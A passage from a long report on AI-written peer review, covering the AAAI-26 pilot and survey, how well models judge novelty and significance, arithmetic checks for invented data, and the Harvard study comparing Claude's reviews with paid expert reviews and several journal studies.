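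The choice of model also affected detection more than the staging did. With one prompt, detection ranged from 14.7% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 59.8% for GPT-5.5. None of the four cheaper models reached that higher rate even with OpenAIReview.

### Faults that disappeared on the way to the final review

In four of the five categories, the final review caught at least as many faults as the matching stage, as expected given that it could draw on all five stages. The exception was significance, where the stage identified 82 of the 154 faults and the final review only 69. The final review therefore left out at least 13 faults that the stage had found, and more if it caught any that the stage had missed.

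They could have been lost at two points. GPT-5 had to fit the findings of five stages into one draft, and it may have left some out or reduced them to a general remark about novelty, which the judge would not count. The self-critique may also have removed some as unsupported, since it is harder to support a doubt about a paper's importance from the manuscript than to show that a sum is wrong. Biswas and colleagues scored the five stages and the final reviews but not the drafts in between, so we can't tell which step was responsible.

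Some of these losses may have improved the review. The two people who inspected the sample agreed that only three of the seven significance faults belonged in a review, so a system that correctly dropped the other four would have lowered its score. An area chair who wants to see everything could read the significance stage's own output, though that would mean reading an even longer document.

### What authors and committee members thought

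Biswas and colleagues also surveyed authors, reviewers and senior committee members. They received 5,834 responses, each about one review. Of these, 2,009 rated an AI review and 3,825 rated a human one. Respondents marked their agreement with a series of statements on a scale from −2 to 2.

The AI reviews scored higher than the human reviews on six of the nine criteria that applied to both. The largest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61), suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54) and the research design (0.49), and being thorough (0.48). Human reviews did better on the other three, as respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (0.38 points), contain technical errors (0.22), and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

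These results are compatible. A review with many technical comments will contain more correct comments and more wrong ones, and a reader can value the correct ones while complaining about the errors.

Committee members also compared the AI review they had read with what they would expect from a person:

| Statement about the AI review | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| It found concerns that a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching | 46.6% | 21.3% |
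| It overlooked points that a human reviewer would likely have caught | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed the respondent's evaluation or interpretation of the paper | 13.8% | 55.6% |

The first two answers support using the AI review to supplement human reviews rather than replace them, as AAAI did, but they concern an imagined human reviewer. Authors could compare the AI review with the actual human reviews of the same paper, and they were less impressed. 34.4% agreed that it had raised important points that the human reviews omitted, and 37.6% disagreed. The last row is also disappointing for a system that found so much. Perhaps most of its points were too small to affect a decision, or the committee had already noticed the ones that mattered.

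In the 320 usable written comments, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was that they judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. The full system also did worst in this category on the SPECS benchmark, and the survey and benchmark are independent enough that their agreement is some evidence of a real weakness. Respondents also often complained that the reviews focused too much on minor issues.

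### How far to trust the survey

Participation was voluntary, anonymous and unpaid, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2025). The 2,009 ratings cover at most 9% of the AI reviews, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond. When asked afterwards, 57.8% of respondents said they had expected AI reviews to be useful and 16.8% said they had not. Respondents seem to have been fairly favorable toward AI reviews, although nobody knows what the people who didn't respond had expected.

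All respondents also knew which review came from AI, which could have influenced their ratings in either direction. Some may have been generous because they were surprised that a machine could find an error in a proof. Others may have been less generous because they object to AI reviewing on principle, as several did in their comments.

Length could explain some of the AI reviews' lead in thoroughness. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) padded ten NeurIPS 2022 reviews with repetition and filler, from an average of 268 words to 755. They showed 458 experienced reviewers either an original or a padded version. The padded reviews scored 4.29 on a seven-point scale and the originals 3.73. The effect was largest on whether the review seemed to cover everything it should. Length is a less convincing explanation for the AI reviews' lead in finding technical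 errors, because the SPECS results also show that the system finds many.

Goldberg and colleagues also found that authors rated a review 1.41 points higher if it recommended accepting their paper rather than rejecting it, even when other people considered the two reviews about equally good. At AAAI-26, only the human reviewers gave recommendations, so authors could not resent an AI review for recommending rejection. This may be one reason authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. It can't be the only reason, because authors whose papers were accepted also found the AI reviews more thorough.

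The overall averages also mix authors and committee members in different proportions. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors are harsher judges than committee members, pooling the two groups makes the human reviews look worse than they would in a comparison within either group. The separate results for authors and for committee members are therefore safer to rely on than the pooled leads of 0.67 and 0.48.

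Some of the human reviews may also have been written with AI. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the pilot's report doesn't address reviewers' own use of AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports that at ICML 2026, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers working under a ban on language models admitted to using one. If AAAI's reviewers behaved similarly, the survey compared a staged AI system with a mixture of human work and chatbot output, and much of that output probably came from simple prompts.

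Neither the survey nor the benchmark shows whether the AI reviews led to better decisions. To measure that, AAAI would have had to withhold the AI review from a random group of papers, but it gave one to every paper in full review. AAAI continued the pilot for its 2027 conference with a revised system. As before, the AI reviews were to include no scores and cover every paper in the first phase of the main track.

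## Novelty and invented results: claims that need evidence from outside the paper

Respondents to the AAAI-26 survey complained most often that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly, even though the system that wrote them could search the web. A model that receives only the manuscript has less evidence to work with. The hypothetical paper about faster text generation claims that no earlier method shares stored results between layers of the model. One precedent would refute this, but a reader who hasn't searched earlier work can't tell whether the claim is true.

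Without search, a model can judge novelty only from its memory and the authors' account of earlier work. The papers most likely to undermine a novelty claim often appear after the training cutoff, in the months before submission, because several groups tend to react to the same recent advance.

A model may also fail to recall older work. Models learn best what many texts repeat, so an idea from a workshop paper with a dozen citations may leave almost no trace, even if the paper was in the training data. The precedent may also come from another field, under a different name. A model may then write that "similar ideas have been explored", which authors cannot check or answer.

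Authors choose which competing methods to mention and how to describe them. Suppose they describe one as "limited to small models" when its inventors had tested it on large ones. A model reviewing the paper may flag the error if it can recall the method well, but otherwise it has no basis for questioning the description. The manuscript can still contain hints of a problem, such as a related-work section with nothing from the past two years, or a competing method that is discussed in the text but missing from the results table. A reviewer can ask about these, but has to consult other papers for the answers.

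### How often models question novelty

In *Mind the Blind Spots*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared the subjects that models and human experts raise. They used 676 submissions that ICLR rejected between 2021 and 2024, which avoided the revised versions of accepted papers. They built the human list from the strengths and weaknesses in each area chair's summary and added detail from the individual reviews. The list contains only the points that mattered for the decision.

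Eight models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, received each paper with a short request for a critical review. Another model, o3-mini, then labelled every point by its target (such as the method or the experiments) and by its aspect (impact, novelty, clarity, validity or none in particular). Its labels agreed well with the researchers' own.

The table shows how often a model criticised a part of the paper when the human experts had criticised it too. Each range covers the eight models.

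| Part of the paper that the experts criticised | Share of these cases in which the model did too |
|---|---|
| Experiments | 87–99% |
| Method | 58–92% |
| Theory | 55–85% |
| Problem and motivation | 12–32% |
| Treatment of earlier research | 4–14% |

When the models criticised a paper's experiments, the experts had also done so about 75% of the time, almost regardless of the model. The top row is less impressive than it looks, because a reviewer who objected to the experiments in every paper would match the experts about as often. The bottom row shows a real gap. The models raised few objections about earlier research, and those were mostly on papers where the experts had raised none.

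Shin and colleagues measure how well models agree with experts about novelty using an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's points that the experts also made with the share of the experts' points that the model also made. A score of 1 is full agreement. For novelty as a weakness, the average was 0.126. For novelty as a strength, the OpenAI and Llama models scored between 0.63 and 0.66. Some of this difference arises because experts often praise novelty, which makes agreement easier. But we would also expect it from a reader who has only the manuscript, because authors explain what is new about their work and don't list the earlier papers that undermine that claim.

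The prompt didn't mention novelty, so the models may have left out doubts they would have raised if asked. Larger models and reasoning models showed the same pattern, which fits a lack of information better than a lack of reasoning ability. These models are old, but the newer ones in *Beyond Imitation* also criticised novelty less than people did.

Training can change how often a model criticises novelty. After Shin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on their review data, it did so about as often as the experts. Yet its overall agreement with the experts about which points applied to which paper was 0.306, lower than that of all eight untrained models (0.339 to 0.373). Although that figure covers every subject and not just novelty, it suggests that the model learned how often reviewers call a paper unoriginal without learning which papers deserve that criticism. The training also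 gave it no access to the earlier work.

### What a search can add

A model with a search tool can look for precedents instead of relying on memory. It turns the paper's claims into queries, reads the titles and abstracts that come back, opens the closest papers and compares them with the claim. It can miss a precedent at any step. If the query finds a precedent 80% of the time, the model opens it 80% of the time, and the model recognises the same idea under another name 80% of the time, the review will mention only about half of all precedents (0.8³ = 0.51). A paper that actually describes the same method is strong evidence against novelty, but finding none is only weak evidence for it because the model can miss so many.

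Huang and Zhou tested a simple form of retrieval for overall ratings, not novelty. GPT-4o-mini rated 232 ICLR 2025 papers, once from their titles and abstracts alone and once with the three most similar papers from a set of 100 ICLR 2024 submissions, along with those papers' scores from human reviewers. The extra papers didn't help. The rank correlation with human scores was 0.42 without them and 0.37 with them, a difference that could easily be chance, and the ratings were 2.13 points too high without them and 2.51 with them.

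This is a poor substitute for a literature search. A set of 100 papers will rarely contain the closest precedent for a new submission, and the researchers chose these papers to help the model set its scores. They attribute the failure to the narrow range of scores in the set. The result still shows that including similar papers in the prompt doesn't automatically improve a verdict.

At AAAI-26, the stage with web search caught about twice as many planted significance faults as a single review prompt, but it also had more specific instructions. Researchers at Harvard paid experts to compare whole reviews, some written with web search and some without. An experiment to isolate the effect of search on novelty assessment would have to use the same model and prompt with and without search, on papers whose closest precedents are known. If search works as intended, it should help most with precedents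 that appeared after the model's training cutoff.

### Is the research worth doing?

A new method may still be unimportant. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell a promising research proposal from a weak one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers were assigned to each question. They scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

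At first, the researchers' preferences matched in only 53% of cases, about what chance would produce. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion and with strong confidence, had scored at least two points apart. Researchers outside the discussion gave the same proposal the higher score 77% of the time.

Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of the 92 pairs, and the worst model did so in about 41%. A model that guesses will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. If all 19 models guessed independently, the best would reach about 60% in roughly four out of ten such tests, so Fable 5's result might be due to chance, based on the overall score alone.

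The details make luck less likely. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, more than three standard errors above chance. Together with the overall figure, this implies it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right. In those 18, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to prefer the one that answered it more directly, although the rubric told the researchers not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models improved by 17 percentage points on these pairs. Fable 5's accuracy also rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning, a gain that none of the four other models in that comparison matched consistently.

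Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. General ability therefore doesn't seem to make a model agree with researchers about which experiments are worth running.

One commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the models had no web search and the people had only about ten minutes per proposal. The second point matches the study's schedule, which allotted 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for 15 proposals. A researcher's quick opinion is a questionable standard for whether an idea is good, and nobody has carried out the 135 proposals to check those opinions.

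A proposal also contains no results, so the judge has no table to compare with the abstract and has to predict how the work would turn out. A finished paper gives a reviewer much more to check, so the 60% is weak evidence of how well a model would review a paper's methods. It is more relevant to how well a model would judge whether the research question was a good one.

Two other studies of proposals found similar weaknesses. *SoundnessBench* (2026) uses proposals reconstructed from ICLR submissions. Llama 3.3, a fairly old open model, recognised 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered unsound and 100% of the sound ones, because it approved nearly everything. A more aggressive prompt raised the first figure to 55.6% but lowered the second to 74.4%, so the model rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals. The average of the two figures rose from 52.7% to 65.0%, which shows that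 the model also became better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones.

In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), GPT-4.1's scores matched the average of a human panel almost as well as an individual human reviewer's did. As with the ICLR scores, ranking was harder, and GPT-4.1 was worse than the individual reviewers at putting proposals for the same research question in the panel's order.

Citations offer a delayed check on published papers. Huang and Zhou found that human scores tracked citations better than any of their model ratings did. Human scores have an advantage in this comparison because they help decide which papers a conference accepts, and acceptance attracts citations. One method, in which GPT-4o-mini rated five papers together, produced scores that still correlated with citations after the researchers had accounted for the human scores. It was also the only method that could rank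 papers within the accepted group. Seeing other papers may help a model judge how unusual one of them is, though these groups were random.

### What the printed numbers can reveal

A manuscript also can't prove that the authors did the work and got the results they report, though it can sometimes disprove this. Suppose a paper reports that ten people rated a chatbot in whole numbers from 1 to 5, with a mean of 3.47. Their ratings must add up to a whole number, but a mean of exactly 3.47 would require a total of 34.7. A total of 34 gives a mean of 3.40 and a total of 35 gives 3.50, so no set of ten ratings can produce the reported mean.

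The GRIM test, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", checks whether a reported mean is possible given the number of answers. For *n* whole-number answers, the possible means are 1/*n* apart. With ten answers, only one in ten two-decimal values is possible. With 100 or more, all of them are, so the test can't detect a wrong mean reported to two decimals. The test also requires the correct *n*. A mean of 3.47 is impossible with ten answers, but if ten people each answered three questions and the authors averaged all 30 answers, a total of 104 gives 3.467, which rounds to 3.47.

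Several other checks need only simple arithmetic:

| What a paper reports | The check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ratings from 1 to 5 with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 2.4 | The standard deviation can't exceed about 2.04 | Impossible |
| 37% of 12 patients recovered | 4 of 12 is 33%, and 5 of 12 is 42% | Impossible |
| 60 patients entered a trial, and the results cover groups of 31 and 28 | 31 + 28 = 59 | One patient needs an explanation |
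| Average pain scores of 4.7 and 2.0 in two groups, with a standard deviation of 0.9 in each | (4.7 − 2.0) / 0.9 = 3 | Possible, but a very large effect |

The limit in the top row comes from the most extreme case, in which every answer is a 1 or a 5. For a mean *m*, the variance is then (5 − *m*)(*m* − 1), or 3.75 here. Multiplying by 10/9, the usual correction for a sample of ten, and taking the square root gives 2.04.

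The last row requires knowledge of the field. A difference of three standard deviations is larger than the height difference between men and women, which is roughly two. Few pain treatments work that well, so a reviewer should ask how the authors measured the difference, but the number alone doesn't show that anything is wrong.

Current models should be good at these checks if the prompt asks for them. GPT-5.5 caught most of the planted numerical errors in astrophysics papers even with a one-sentence prompt. A Python interpreter makes the arithmetic more reliable.

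A failed check doesn't prove fraud, because typing mistakes, missing answers and unreported exclusions can also produce impossible numbers and are probably more common than invented data. A passed check is even less informative, because statistics calculated correctly from an invented dataset are as consistent with one another as those from a real one.

Passing arithmetic checks is weak evidence that a paper's data are real. Suppose that 2% of papers in some field contain invented data, and that the checks flag 30% of these, along with 5% of honest papers that contain ordinary mistakes. Among 10,000 papers, the checks flag 60 of the 200 with invented data and 490 of the 9,800 honest ones. A flagged paper then has an 11% chance of containing invented data, and a paper that passes has a 1.5% chance, only slightly below the original 2%. These rates are made up, but a pass is weak evidence whenever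 the checks miss most papers with invented data.

### Withdrawn papers and fake ones

The three-pass system from *Beyond Imitation* raised the stated reason for withdrawal only about one time in six on Zhang and Abernethy's collection of papers withdrawn from arXiv. Authors usually withdraw a paper because they have found an honest mistake, such as a gap in a proof, and the mistake is often visible in the text. There is no good reason to expect a manuscript-only reviewer to detect invented data more often than it detects these mistakes, and some reason to expect it to do worse, because invented data leaves no such gap in the text.

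When retracted papers are used to test fraud detection, a model may recall the fraud from its training data instead of detecting it in the manuscript, because journals publish retraction notices and well-known frauds attract news coverage. For a fair test, the model would need to review both papers retracted after its training cutoff and similar papers that remain in good standing.

Faked papers avoid the memory problem, and worries about them have reached the general press, including a July 2026 *Science News* report by Ananya (2026), *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. But the number of fake papers a model accepts measures how easily fabrication fools it only if we also know how many real papers it accepts.

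Verma describes a baseline in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, using the association's own reviewer guidelines. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini accepted almost all of them, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted nearly two-thirds. The conference accepted less than 25% of its submissions. This comparison could exaggerate the models' leniency, because the 137 manuscripts may have been better than the average submission and the models may have seen the published versions in training.

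GPT-4o accepts almost any paper, so its acceptance of a fake one would be little evidence about whether it can detect fakes. Suppose one model accepts 95% of fake papers and 98% of real ones, while another accepts 20% of both. A conference that used the second model would publish fewer fakes, but only because the model rejects 80% of all papers, real ones included. It can't tell the two apart. To measure detection, researchers have to compare a model's acceptance rates for fake and real papers. They also have to read its comments, since a review can raise a doubt about the data and still recommend acceptance.

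Access to the files behind a paper changes what a reviewer can find. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) examines papers that AI agents produced from idea to write-up. It compares the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated paper reviewer, with a review that takes the research files into account. It concludes that the automated reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation", and the review with the files revealed three kinds of failure. We would expect this if some of the most serious problems are discrepancies between what the agents did and what they wrote.

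### Which evidence would settle the matter

Different evidence is useful for each claim in the hypothetical paper about faster text generation and the survey of ten people. Most of that evidence still leaves some uncertainty.

| Claim | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier method shares stored results between layers | A literature search and a careful reading of the closest papers | A precedent that the search missed |
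| A rival method takes 70 milliseconds per token | The rival's paper, or a run of its code | Whether the authors gave the rival suitable settings |
| The new method takes 40 milliseconds | A rerun on similar hardware | Whether the authors ran it before they wrote the number down |
| The model answered 810 of 1,000 questions correctly | Its saved answers and the answer key | Whether the model produced those answers, until someone reruns it |
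| Ten people gave a mean rating of 3.5 | The individual ratings | Whether those people took part |

Data alone cannot show that results are genuine, because someone who can invent a mean can also invent the ratings behind it. An investigator would want recruitment records, consent forms or the original log files, and a sceptical colleague might prefer to repeat the study. Repeating a study is usually cheaper in computer science than in medicine, where it can require another trial with hundreds of patients.

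Human reviewers can see more of this evidence than a manuscript-only model, but they seldom use it. Most of the *Nature*-family papers that Kim and colleagues studied came with source code, but reviewers short of time often don't open it. A tool-assisted model could open the code of every submission, which no conference could ask its volunteer reviewers to do. AAAI's system didn't do this because it received only the PDF.

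## Whole reviews compared: paid experts at Harvard, and journals with other results

Authors and editors receive a whole review, good points and mistakes together, so several studies compare complete human and AI reviews of the same papers. The results depend partly on the human reviewers, since a hurried, unpaid reviewer is easier to outperform than a careful one. King and Worthington chose the most careful reviewers they could find. Their October 2026 paper makes the strongest case so far for manuscript-only reviews, although its best-known results come from a version of the model that could search the web.

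The human reviews come from rapidPeer, a service at Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, which King directs. The service gives scholars feedback on a draft before they submit it to a journal. Specialists pick the reviewers from other universities, and the service pays them well and may hire them again if they do a good job. Reviewers must read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive comments, but they don't have to judge whether it is good enough for a particular journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high. Former journal editors told the researchers that the reviews were among the best they had seen.

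The sample covers all 124 eligible submissions from 2019 to 2026. Ten had two reviewers, so there are 134 human reviews. According to rapidPeer's *About the Journal*, the service accepts only research on human beings as whole organisms, so a study of how a liver enzyme works would not qualify.

### Claude with and without search

Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest reasoning setting, reviewed every paper twice. In King and Worthington's "matched" condition, it received the anonymous manuscript, including figures and tables, and the same guidelines as the human reviewers. It had no tools, so it reviewed each paper from the manuscript alone. The human reviewers had slightly more information because they could open supplementary files.

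In the tuned condition, Claude also had a purpose-written prompt and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review. Sina's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the study, describes the prompt as instructing Claude to look for earlier research that the authors had missed, cite only works it had found, start with the two or three most important problems, and leave out courtesies and padding. King and Worthington wrote the prompt before any judging began and did not adjust it to the judge's scores.

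The judge was GPT-5.5, which is made by a different company than Claude. It compared the two reviews of each paper once in each order, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 picked it both times. This guards against a bias toward whichever review comes first. If GPT-5.5 had picked at random, the AI review would have won only a quarter of the pairs.

With the tuned reviews, GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in 132 pairs and the human review in none. In the other two pairs, its choice changed when the order of the reviews changed (EconoTimes, *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons*, 2026). One of the paper's charts seems to show 134 wins, but the discrepancy is too small to matter. GPT-5.5 made these choices from the reviews alone, but when it also had the manuscript, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs (Dolan, *AI-written peer reviews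 outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, 2026).

GPT-5.5 also rated the reviews from 0 to 10, overall and in up to seven areas:

| Average rating | Human reviews | Claude with search |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| Sources | 4.73 | 9.55 |
| Figures and tables | 2.95 | 7.57 |

Without search or the special prompt, Claude averaged 8.2 on papers submitted up to 2022 and 8.1 on those from 2025 and 2026. Judging by these papers, about four-fifths of its lead over the human reviewers came from the manuscript and the ordinary guidelines.

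Search made the most visible difference to the comments on sources. Claude won 62% of the comparisons in this area without search and all of them with it. The prompt changed too, so the study does not isolate the effect of search, but no prompt can give a model papers that were not in its training data. Sina reports that the tuned reviews cited 651 works with a standard identifier, all of which exist. In a sample of 100 citations whose use could be assessed, 99 suited the point Claude was making. This check goes further than the citation check at AAAI-26.

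The human reviews received low ratings for figures and tables because many did not mention them. GPT-5.5 had selected beforehand which areas applied to each paper, so a reviewer who saw nothing wrong with the figures and did not comment on them would have lost points. That penalty is reasonable at rapidPeer, which asks for comprehensive feedback, but a journal editor might be happy with a reviewer who ignored the figures and explained why the main comparison was invalid.

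### False statements about the paper

A thorough and well-organised review can still misdescribe the paper. King and Worthington therefore had a model break the human and AI reviews into statements and compare each one with the manuscript, without being told who wrote it. The AI reviews were Claude's from the matched condition, so the comparison applies directly to manuscript-only reviewing. The model marked a statement as false only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. For example, a complaint that the paper lacks robustness tests would be false if Section 5 described them.

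| | Human reviews | Claude without search |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that found a false statement | 152 of 956 (15.9%) | 57 of 1,039 (5.5%) |
| Reviews with at least one false statement | 64.2% | 37.1% |

The checking seems reliable. People reviewed 90 of the model's decisions and agreed with 87, and the other three were all unfair to Claude. The researchers also inserted 258 statements that they had reversed by changing a few words. The model caught all of them and rejected none of 258 true statements.

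Du and colleagues had already found that misunderstanding the paper was more typical of human reviewers than of models. Claude's 5.5% is close to Guo's figures for two other versions of Claude Opus. But more than a third of Claude's reviews contained a false statement, so an author needs to check each criticism before acting on it.

A review can have a low error rate even if its criticisms aren't worth making. In a review of the invented paper about faster text generation, a request to test more language models could never count as false, even if the tests would add little. Statements that the manuscript could neither confirm nor contradict were included in the total as non-errors, so a reviewer could lower the error rate by making many vague requests.

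### Length, style and memory

Readers tend to rate longer reviews higher, so King and Worthington looked separately at the 44 pairs of reviews of about equal length. The AI review won all 44. A result this one-sided would be unlikely if the AI's true loss rate in such comparisons were above about 7%.

Claude rewrote all 134 human reviews in its own style, without changing the arguments, to test whether GPT-5.5 simply rates reviews higher for sounding like a language model. None of the rewritten reviews won, and their average rating fell from 5.93 to 5.87, so polished wording explains little of the gap. The test does not cover the choice of what to criticise. If GPT-5.5 and Claude both give more weight to a comment on every section than a scientist would, a human review that makes one deep point will lose in any style.

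Weak human reviewers don't explain the result either. The researchers kept only the highest-rated 40% of human reviews and took the 28 pairs in which the human review came closest to the AI review, and the AI review still won every pair.

Memory is a more serious concern with papers as old as 2019, because Claude may have seen the published versions and later work on the same questions in training. That should have helped it more on the older drafts than on those from 2025 and 2026, but its ratings of 8.2 and 8.1 hardly differ. This is good evidence against a large effect on the matched reviews. It doesn't rule out a similar problem with search, which could have led Claude to the published version of an older draft, including changes the human reviewer had asked for.

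### What three editors preferred

The human judgments matter a great deal because both the reviewer and the main judge were language models. Three former editors of leading journals each compared ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews without knowing where they came from. They preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, and one editor chose it every time.

According to Sina, the editors agreed with one another 80% of the time and with GPT-5.5 87% of the time, so their views were closer to the AI judge's than to their colleagues'. The 87% is weak evidence of shared judgment, because GPT-5.5 chose the AI review almost every time. The editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, so a judge that always chose it would have agreed with them just as often.

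The first figure is more informative. The editors must have seen the same pairs for their agreement to be measured, so the 30 judgments cover ten papers. If 80% is the average agreement between two editors, all three must have preferred the AI review for seven papers, two of the three for two papers, and only one for the last paper. A majority therefore chose the AI review for nine of the ten papers. With so few papers, the true share could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%.

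Li, the bioinformatician who criticised the clinical trial comparison, objects that the editors could not judge the scientific depth of the reviews because they had not read the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would. EconoTimes confirms that they had not read the manuscripts. An editor comparing two reviews of the invented paper might be impressed by an objection to its p-value, but would have to calculate the value from the paper's numbers to know whether the objection was right.

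King and Worthington partly answer this. Their check of individual statements found fewer false ones in Claude's reviews, and GPT-5.5 hardly changed its verdicts when it had the manuscript. It remains unclear whether the reviews found the problems that matter most to people who work on the subject. A language model with the manuscript may miss the same deep problem as the model that wrote the review.

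Li also doubts that an AI should be the judge at all, citing Baumann and colleagues, who criticise the practice because language models think alike. Choosing a judge from another company protects against a model's bias towards text from its own developer's models. King and Worthington went further by having Claude and GPT models take turns as reviewer and judge in 416 comparisons. The AI reviews won more than 90% of the time with either judge, but swapping the two models can't reveal a preference they share. The only evidence that doesn't depend on an AI judge is the editors' choices on ten papers, which also favour the AI, though by a smaller margin than GPT-5.5's choices.

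Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, finds a win rate of almost 100% suspicious because effects in research are usually much weaker. The comparison is a little misleading, because a win rate measures how consistent a preference is, and even a small advantage produces 100% if it appears in every pair. For example, if one reviewer always comments on the figures and the other seldom does, a judge who cares about figures will choose the first nearly every time.

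Erz has two more specific objections. The first is that nearly all the papers were quantitative. King and Worthington describe a wider range that includes purely qualitative studies, but a handful of those would not show how well Claude reviews an ethnography. The second is that a language model came up with the areas in which the judge compared the reviews, and nobody checked them against areas chosen by people. But Dolan describes them as rapidPeer's own evaluation areas. GPT-5.5 certainly decided which of them applied to each paper. Whichever account is right, this second objection weakens the results for separate areas more than the results on false statements or the editors' choices.

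In the same essay, Erz credits the researchers with careful checks and a fair discussion of the study's limits, and calls language models excellent at reviewing papers. Erz routinely uses one to check drafts for remaining problems before any colleague sees them.

### A better review or a better paper?

King and Worthington did not measure whether authors who received the AI reviews wrote better papers, or test whether the reviews would help an editor decide what to publish. They say more evidence is needed to apply the results beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences. They also disclose that they helped create and run the service, a conflict of interest that should have favoured the human reviewers, if anyone.

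Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, supports the study's conclusion where a review aims to help authors improve a paper. In March 2026, Turner and two colleagues had proposed using AI for quality control and leaving judgments of novelty and feasibility to people. After reading the Harvard results, Turner thinks this may have been too cautious for that purpose. Turner still wants an accountable person to decide whether a sound paper is important enough for a particular journal.

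This distinction fits the study well. The rapidPeer guidelines call for broad, constructive suggestions, not a verdict, and a model that comments on everything has an advantage at that task. Turner also reports that Paul Bloom, the editor of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, gave Claude a paper he had already submitted elsewhere. Claude's review recommended rejection and two more studies, and Bloom wished he had tried it before submitting. An author can ignore such advice when it is bad, so the mistakes do little harm.

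Li's main worry is the ordinary review cycle at journals, where authors usually have to answer every comment. Li has seen an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on a single paper. At 20 minutes per reply, answering them would take more than ten hours, and much longer if a comment calls for a new analysis. A review can be more accurate than a human one and still take up more of the author's time than it is worth. King and Worthington's tuned prompt, with its instruction to begin with the most important problems and not to pad, might reduce the burden, but nobody in their study had to answer the reviews.

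### Comparisons at medical and biology journals

Studies at journals have produced mixed results. In a 2026 paper in the *Postgraduate Medical Journal*, Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared ChatGPT's reviews of 119 *BMJ Open* articles with those of the journal's human reviewers. The human reviews contained more detailed and more varied points of substance. They conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgment and awareness of context.

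*AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, half accepted and half rejected. Two editors compared reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with the journal's human reviews, without knowing which were which. They rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

A third study, whose researchers include an editor at the *BMJ*, has released only preliminary results, from five submissions. The full study will cover 200. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues gave five models the same single prompt. An experienced editor then rated the AI and human reviews from 1 to 5 on an established eight-question questionnaire. The AI reviews averaged 4.12 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, compared with 2.70 for the human reviews. For comments on the writing,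 organisation, tables and figures, the averages were 3.72 and 1.80.

| | Papers | AI reviewer | Human reviews | Basis of comparison | Better reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Worthington | 124 drafts about human beings | Claude Opus 4.8 | 134, by paid experts | GPT-5.5 and three former editors | AI |
| Rajakumar and colleagues | 119 *BMJ Open* articles | ChatGPT | The journal's | Detail and variety of the points | Human |
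| Zancanaro and colleagues | 40 cardiology manuscripts | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini | 77, from the journal's files | Two editors | AI on five of seven criteria |
| Alahdab and colleagues | 5 *BMJ* submissions | GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 10, for the journal | One editor | AI on several questions |

The quality of the human reviewers can't explain the split in results. If it did, rapidPeer's paid experts should have been the hardest for the AI to beat, but it beat them by the widest margin.

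Better models are a more plausible explanation, since Opus 4.8 at its highest setting is probably much stronger than the version of ChatGPT that reviewed the *BMJ Open* articles. But the *BMJ* editor also gave high ratings to models from 2024 and 2025, so a weak model's reviews aren't always rated worse.

The basis of comparison may matter as much. Rajakumar and colleagues compared the substance of the points. The editors' criteria in the other two studies were broader, and the *BMJ* questionnaire gives separate credit for constructiveness and for comments on presentation, which even older models provide reliably. A model could therefore do well with editors and poorly on a comparison of substance. This can't fully explain the different results, because the *BMJ* editor also thought the models were better at identifying strengths and weaknesses.

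ChatGPT may also have been at a disadvantage with the *BMJ Open* papers if it received the revised articles instead of the original submissions. To separate these explanations, a study would have to give an old and a new model the same original submissions and compare the reviews in both ways. None of the four did this.

### Who should judge a review?

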